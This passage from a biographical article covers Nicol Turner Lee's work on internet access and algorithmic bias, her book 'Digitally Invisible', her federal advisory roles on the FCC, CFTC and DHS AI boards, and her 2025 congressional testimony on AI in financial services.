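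Fairness is also harder to measure than a refrigerator's electricity use, and her own 2019 paper says there is no simple metric for it. COMPAS would qualify for the label under Northpointe's test but not under ProPublica's. Before anyone could award the label, the groups setting the standards would have to choose which test to use for each kind of decision. Having them choose in public might be the most useful part of the scheme.

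### *Digitally Invisible*

Meanwhile Turner Lee was finishing a book on her older subject, internet access. Colgate University had listed it as a 2021 title, but *Digitally Invisible: How the Internet Is Creating the New Underclass* (2024) came out on 6 August 2024. One reader's *digitally invisible book review* (2024) describes this underclass as people whom the move to a digital economy and society has systematically pushed to the margins. They include people of colour, older people, rural residents and farmers in remote areas, a wider group than the one she had represented at MMTC.

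Marketplace's *With the internet now a necessity* (2024) introduced an interview with Turner Lee by recalling a photograph from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It showed two girls doing schoolwork on laptops in the car park of a Taco Bell in California, using the restaurant's free Wi-Fi. They had computers and knew how to use them, but without Wi-Fi at home they were still shut out of an ordinary school day.

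The subtitle's causal claim needs some care. In the 2010 survey, people with low incomes and little schooling were the least likely to have broadband, so much of their disadvantage came before their lack of a connection. In Brookings' *The realities of being digitally invisible in the 21st century* (2024), Turner Lee likewise describes people whose demography, location and circumstances hold them back when they have no internet access. The claim works better if it is about schools, employers and clinics moving online. A family without a connection missed very little in 1995, but being offline makes a family poorer once those services have moved.

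Her evidence is mainly the stories of people living without the internet, which she gathered on a listening tour, and her own experience. Such stories are good at showing how someone without a connection can miss out on a job or a medical appointment, but they can't show how often this happens or how much of a person's hardship would remain once they had a connection. The publisher's claim that "no one cared until the whole world had to go online" is also hard to reconcile with the FCC's 2010 plan, or with the previous twenty-odd years of her own career.

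She proposes universal access to both new and existing communications networks, through much more forceful public programmes. The 2024 review considered what the book meant for policy in that year's election. In *Review of Digitally Invisible*, in the journal *Education Review*, Alothman (2025) cites a round of more than $60.6 million in federal digital equity grants that the Biden administration announced in December 2024.

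She kept working on internet access after the book. In October 2025 she spoke to Marketplace about the FCC's decision to end a programme that had subsidised Wi-Fi on school buses and let libraries lend mobile hotspots.

### Access to AI and protection from it

Online job applications involve both of Turner Lee's subjects, internet access and algorithmic bias. People need a connection to apply, and even then a human may never read their application. In Chicago, Turner Lee had helped people submit these applications. At the 2022 Brookings webinar, she described applicants who do not know that software has already rejected them, perhaps because they failed to make eye contact with the camera or sat in bad light. She said she wanted people to be active participants in these systems and not just "data attributes".

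In 2023 she launched the AI Equity Lab at Brookings. Its stated aim is to promote inclusive, ethical and non-discriminatory AI in the United States and the Global South, including India, Southeast Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and the African Union. At the webinar the previous autumn, she had promised a framework called "an anti-racist approach to AI", which may have been a forerunner of the Lab. Her Brookings biography describes the Lab's aims but not its results, so it is hard to say what the Lab has added to her earlier work.

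In *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It’s Time to Ban Generative AI*, Friedler and Turner Lee (2025) called for schools to stop students using generative AI for essays, homework, studying and coding until researchers know how it affects learning and there are enough safeguards for children. They would make one exception, for classes about AI itself, and they also wanted training for teachers. Sorelle Friedler is a computer scientist at Haverford College and a former White House official.

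Friedler and Turner Lee argue that students learn by doing the work, so a tool that supplies the answer takes away what they learn from. Friedler saw this in her own teaching. Some students who had relied on AI in introductory programming courses did not know how to begin when they reached a third-year course whose assignments the tools could not do. Her experience is a real warning, but it comes from university students in one subject. She and Turner Lee acknowledge that they do not know whether every use is harmful. They put the burden of proof on the technology because schools took years to react to mobile phones.

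The call for a school ban seems at odds with Turner Lee's decades of work to get poor families online. She and Friedler answer that AI companies have misused the word "equity" to mean getting their products to working-class students. They want "ubiquitous access to these tools" and equal protection from their misuse. They point out that wealthy Silicon Valley schools restricted phones long before most others did, and they worry that poorer children will be left with the machines while richer ones learn to think for themselves. A school ban would not resolve this concern, since students with good internet connections and attentive parents could still use AI at home with help.

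In September 2026, the two largest US school districts adopted policies of this kind. New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. In *Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Klein (2026) attributes both policies to parents' concerns about technology in schools and does not mention the op-ed as a cause. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein it would be very difficult, and maybe impossible, to switch off generative AI across whole schools.

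Turner Lee and West also argued in a report that data centres need community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises a locality benefits such as jobs or money in return for its support. In May 2026 she spoke to the *New York Times* about the effect of data centres on rural communities, some of which her book describes as short of internet access. She had named health care as a high-risk use of AI in 2022, and in April 2026 she took part in an Axios event about AI and mental health support for children.

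She uses "high-risk" AI to mean systems that make decisions about things like loans, jobs and medical care. No statement by her has turned up so far on whether AI could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026), a September collection by Brookings scholars, discusses that question, but it is unclear whether she contributed. West hosted the TechTank episode on the subject that month, Brookings' *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026), with Tom Wheeler and Bill Galston as guests. Her own episode in November, with Vilas Dhar, was about making AI more inclusive and paying for it to reach everyone.

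## Government advisory roles and testimony

Turner Lee has sat on government advisory bodies since 2011. Most were federal advisory committees, which US agencies set up under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 to get advice from outsiders. The head of the agency usually picks the members, and the agency has to renew the committee's charter every two years. Meetings are normally public. According to the FCC's *Agenda Released for the March 27, 2024 Meeting* (2024), anyone could watch that meeting online, email questions or file written comments. A committee can recommend almost anything within its subject, including new rules or laws, but it cannot make rules, and the agency can ignore its advice.

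Her Brookings profile still lists several of these seats in the present tense, although the government closed two of the bodies in early 2025. *Nicol Turner Lee, Ph.D*, the biography Congress posted when she testified that September, mentions that she has served on boards but doesn't name them.

| Body | Her role | Known dates | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC diversity committees | Member, working group chair, then vice chair | 2011 to January 2025, with gaps | Closed |
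| State Department communications committee | Adviser | From 2015 | Unclear |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission technology committee | Member, subcommittee co-chair | In post in May 2024 | Unclear |
| Homeland Security AI board | Member | April 2024 to January 2025 | Closed |
| New York financial innovation board | Member | Not given | Unclear |
| National Academies facial recognition committee | Member | Until 2023 | Work finished |
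| Partnership on AI | Board member | Not given | Listed by Brookings only |

### The FCC's diversity committees

The FCC first appointed her to the committee in September 2011, when she was at the Joint Center (FCC, 2011). The committee advised on helping historically disadvantaged people enter the communications industries, on broadband access and adoption, and on making the workforce more diverse. Turner-Lee dates her service from 2012 to 2014 and says she chaired the "Unlicensed Subcommittee", which presumably dealt with unlicensed spectrum, the radio frequencies that devices such as Wi-Fi routers can use without a licence.

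The committee's charter expired, and the FCC created a successor in 2017, according to Next TV's *FCC Names Diversity Committee Members*. Turner Lee became chair of its working group on diversity in the tech sector. In Gov1's *FCC advisory committee on diversity and digital empowerment lays out tasks ahead*, she suggested that people without a connection could get online at churches and open businesses.

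In 2021 the FCC renamed this committee the Communications Equity and Diversity Council and expanded its focus from media to the whole technology sector (Benton Institute, *FCC Acting Chairwoman Rosenworcel Expands Focus of Diversity Advisory Committee*). The FCC made Turner Lee a vice chair that November (FCC, 2021). She kept the post for the council's second two-year term, which began in June 2023, although the council did not meet under its new charter until March 2024. The other vice chair was Susan Au Allen of the US Pan Asian American Chamber of Commerce Education Foundation. Other members included David Honig, Turner Lee's co-author at MMTC, and people from AT&T, Comcast, Verizon, Microsoft, and civil rights and consumer groups.

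One of the council's reports advised states and cities on preventing digital discrimination, meaning unequal treatment in where companies build broadband and who can use it. According to Speed Matters' *FCC report offers recommendations on preventing digital discrimination*, a working group produced the report using the whole council's findings, so it was not Turner Lee's own work.

The FCC's *Communications Equity and Diversity Council Meeting Minutes* (2023) record that the council unanimously adopted another set of recommendations in June 2023. It asked the FCC to develop a national digital skills strategy and to press Congress for measures to help women and minorities own broadcast stations. It also wanted federal broadband programmes to support "non-traditional anchor institutions", such as health clinics and religious organisations. Anchor institutions are places, like schools, through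 which a programme can reach a whole neighbourhood. This approach is close to the thinking behind the Grand Boulevard study, as is the "asset mapping" included in the proposed skills strategy.

Turner Lee asked whether the skills report was meant for an office in the FCC or for the agencies doing the work. One of its writers answered that they had considered designing a joint effort between agencies but had narrowed their scope, and that the next council might take it up. She also asked how to get other agencies to support the new kinds of anchor institution, and acknowledged that Congress might have to define the term. Both questions were important because no agency had to act on anything the council had just adopted.

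The council closed five months before its second charter expired. On 21 January 2025 the FCC announced that its new chairman, Brendan Carr, was ending the agency's diversity, equity and inclusion work. Carr called such efforts discriminatory and a waste of public money, and cited an executive order that President Trump had issued the day before. He declared the council's work complete and terminated it, according to TV Tech's *FCC Chair Carr Ends FCC’s Promotion of DEI* (2025). As a commissioner, Carr had given welcoming remarks at the June 2023 meeting.

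Commissioner Anna Gomez, a Democrat who had chaired the previous committee, objected. In *Commissioner Gomez on Culture Wars and Ending Diversity Equity and Inclusion Efforts*, she pointed out that Congress had ordered the FCC to prevent digital discrimination, and argued that the agency would struggle to do so without studying the causes of inequality. Such committees had existed at the FCC since 2003.

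Much less is known about her work for the State Department, whose Advisory Committee on International Communications and Information Policy she joined in 2015. The State Department (2016) describes the members as specialists from telecommunications companies, trade associations, policy institutions and universities, with a purely advisory role. The department later added "Cyber" to the committee's name, but Brookings lists her under the old name, so its entry may not be current. No committee recommendation involving her has turned up so far.

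### AI in financial markets

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, has had a Technology Advisory Committee since 1999, according to Global Trading's *CFTC technology committee makes ‘responsible’ AI recommendations* (2024). Turner Lee co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the committee's report on AI and helped present it on 2 May 2024.

The report warned of biased decisions, leaks of personal information and poor data. It made five recommendations, which Akin Gump's *CFTC TAC Advances Recommendations to CFTC on Responsible AI in Financial Markets* (2024) and Hedge Fund Law Report's *CFTC’s Report Calls for Engagement and Development of AI Risk Management Frameworks* summarise. The CFTC should:

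1. hold a public roundtable and ask the industry how it uses AI
2. adopt a framework for managing AI risks
3. take stock of the regulations that already apply
4. align its policies with those of other agencies
5. gain more AI expertise of its own

For the second, the subcommittee pointed to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and reducing an AI system's risks. According to ML Strategies, the report also suggested writing parts of the framework into CFTC rules, which would have made them legally binding, but only the CFTC could do this. It is unclear whether the CFTC took up any of the five, or whether Turner Lee is still on the committee.

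Brookings also lists her on the Financial Innovation Advisory Board of the New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state. Federal rules on advisory committees do not cover the board because it is a state body. Her Brookings profile is the only source found so far for this seat, and it lists nothing the board has produced.

### The Homeland Security AI board

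Turner Lee's clearest formal tie to AI safety policy was the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). President Biden had called for the board in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Under DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the Secretary of Homeland Security appointed the members and chaired the board without a vote. The Secretary exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because of its sensitive subject, so unlike the FCC council, it did not have to meet in public.

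"Safety" on this board meant protecting critical infrastructure, such as the systems that supply electricity, food, transport and internet service. The members were to advise on new risks from using AI in those systems and on safeguards for the companies that run them. The founding notice does not mention the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI, though it allowed the board to consider topics beyond those listed.

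The board had 22 members at its launch in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft CEOs appointed to new federal AI advisory board*. Turner Lee was among the smaller number of members from research and civil society, as was Maya Wiley, who led a coalition of civil rights groups. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* reported complaints that nobody on the board represented open source developers.

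After the first meeting, in early May, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said members had told him that the civil rights implications of AI "really are part and parcel of safety". GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* does not identify who made the point, which fits Turner Lee's work on algorithmic bias and Wiley's work equally well.

In November 2024, DHS and the board issued a framework for using AI in critical infrastructure. It set out separate responsibilities for five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Miliard, in *DHS intros framework for AI safety and security, in healthcare and elsewhere*, lists the three dangers it covered:

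- attacks that use AI
- attacks on AI systems themselves
- failures in how people design or install AI

The framework was voluntary. eWeek reported that DHS hoped AI companies would promote it, since their leaders had helped write it. Their involvement may have made companies more willing to follow it, but it also meant many of those who wrote it were advising on their own responsibilities. How much Turner Lee contributed is unknown.

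The board lasted less than a year. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the acting secretary ended all memberships on DHS advisory committees, according to a letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) asking the department to reinstate them. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board and seven other bodies, effective 7 March. The notice cites an order to shrink the federal bureaucracy and does not criticize the board's work.

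### Facial recognition and the Partnership on AI

Turner Lee served until 2023 on a facial recognition committee at the National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science. According to Brookings, the committee studied police use of the technology and resulted from a Biden executive order.

The National Academies published the committee's report, *Facial Recognition Technology*, in January 2024. The committee concluded that the technology had advanced faster than the law, and that many systems still produced more false matches for some demographic groups than for others. More accurate systems would still raise concerns because they make it easier to track people. The committee called on the federal government to act on privacy, fairness and civil liberties. The committee's members reached these conclusions jointly, but the finding on false matches is consistent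 with what Turner Lee and her co-authors wrote about face-matching in 2019.

Brookings also describes her as an active board member of the Partnership on AI, a private nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together to work on responsible AI. Its guidance has no legal force. The profile gives no dates for this role or for her role on the New York board.

### Two House hearings in September 2025

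After two of her advisory bodies ended, Turner Lee made similar arguments to Congress. On 17 September 2025 she told a House Oversight subcommittee not to weaken state laws that protect consumers from AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025) reported that she wanted human oversight, disclosure and independent audits of automated decisions. Another witness, the economist Samuel Hammond, focused on how fast AI was improving. PYMNTS's *US House Panel Examines AI’s Rapid Advances, Risks and Impacts* reported his warning that AI systems might soon speed up research by helping to design their successors.

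The next day she appeared before a House Financial Services subcommittee, which was looking at how banks and other financial firms use AI. The chairman, Bryan Steil, asked whether AI would need a new regulatory regime, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *House Financial Services Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI in the US* (2025). Turner Lee's written answer was mostly that Congress should first enforce the laws it already had. Turner Lee (2025), in *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, made five recommendations:

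1. **Enforce existing law.** Congress should fund regulators properly and protect their independence, especially the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which the Trump administration had cut back.
2. **Require disclosure.** Firms should tell customers when an algorithm contributes to a decision that could go against them, even if a human makes the final choice. They should also be able to explain the result.
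3. **Develop models responsibly.** Developers should use representative data and test for fairness before release.
4. **Prepare for AI agents**, systems that carry out complex tasks with little direction. Firms should monitor them continuously and keep a human expert involved, and lawmakers need to work out who is liable for their decisions.
5. **Teach people about AI in finance**, along with basic computer skills and better access to home broadband.

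Turner Lee was mainly worried about lending. Almost 50 million American adults have too little credit history for common scoring models, and Black consumers are twice as likely as white consumers to have no score or a poor one. Lenders can now use other data, such as a person's type of phone or email provider. These can be proxies for race or wealth, but some new data could also help people whom the old models cannot score. Turner Lee cited research on using more varied data to reduce bias, but did not explain how a regulator should tell useful data from a proxy for race.

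She cited a July 2025 settlement as an example of existing law at work. The Massachusetts attorney general reached the $2.5 million agreement with a student loan company that had failed to take reasonable steps against unfair lending by its AI models. The attorney general needed staff and the will to bring the case, but no new AI law.

The fifth recommendation came from her earlier work on the digital divide. People without an internet connection at home may have to do their banking on public computers, where they can expose personal information. She criticised the recent elimination of the Digital Equity Act, which would have paid for some of the basic training they need.

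Regulatory sandboxes were the main point of dispute. In 2019 she and her co-authors had recommended them as a way to test products under lighter rules, but by 2025 she was more cautious. She objected to proposals, including one from Senator Ted Cruz, that would let companies apply for waivers from regulations, and noted that the CFPB had found its own experiments entrenched one company's advantages. She still supported sandboxes that tested for bias, if they included disclosure, monitoring and some enforcement.

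French Hill, who chaired the full House Financial Services Committee, was promoting a bill to create AI "innovation labs" at financial regulators. The committee presented the labs as a balance between innovation and consumer protection. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, cited Turner Lee's testimony when it warned that AI could worsen discrimination in lending.

The other four witnesses were Daniel Gorfine, a former CFTC official; Matthew Reisman of a data policy think tank inside a law firm; David Cox of IBM; and Christian Lau of the AI company Dynamo AI. No direct disagreement between any of them and Turner Lee has been found so far. PYMNTS's *House Hearing Spotlights Banking’s AI Promise and Pitfalls* reported that Gorfine told the subcommittee AI in financial services was "not new", since firms had used advanced analytics from the 1980s. Turner Lee agreed that AI wasn't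 new, which supports her case for starting with the laws already in force.
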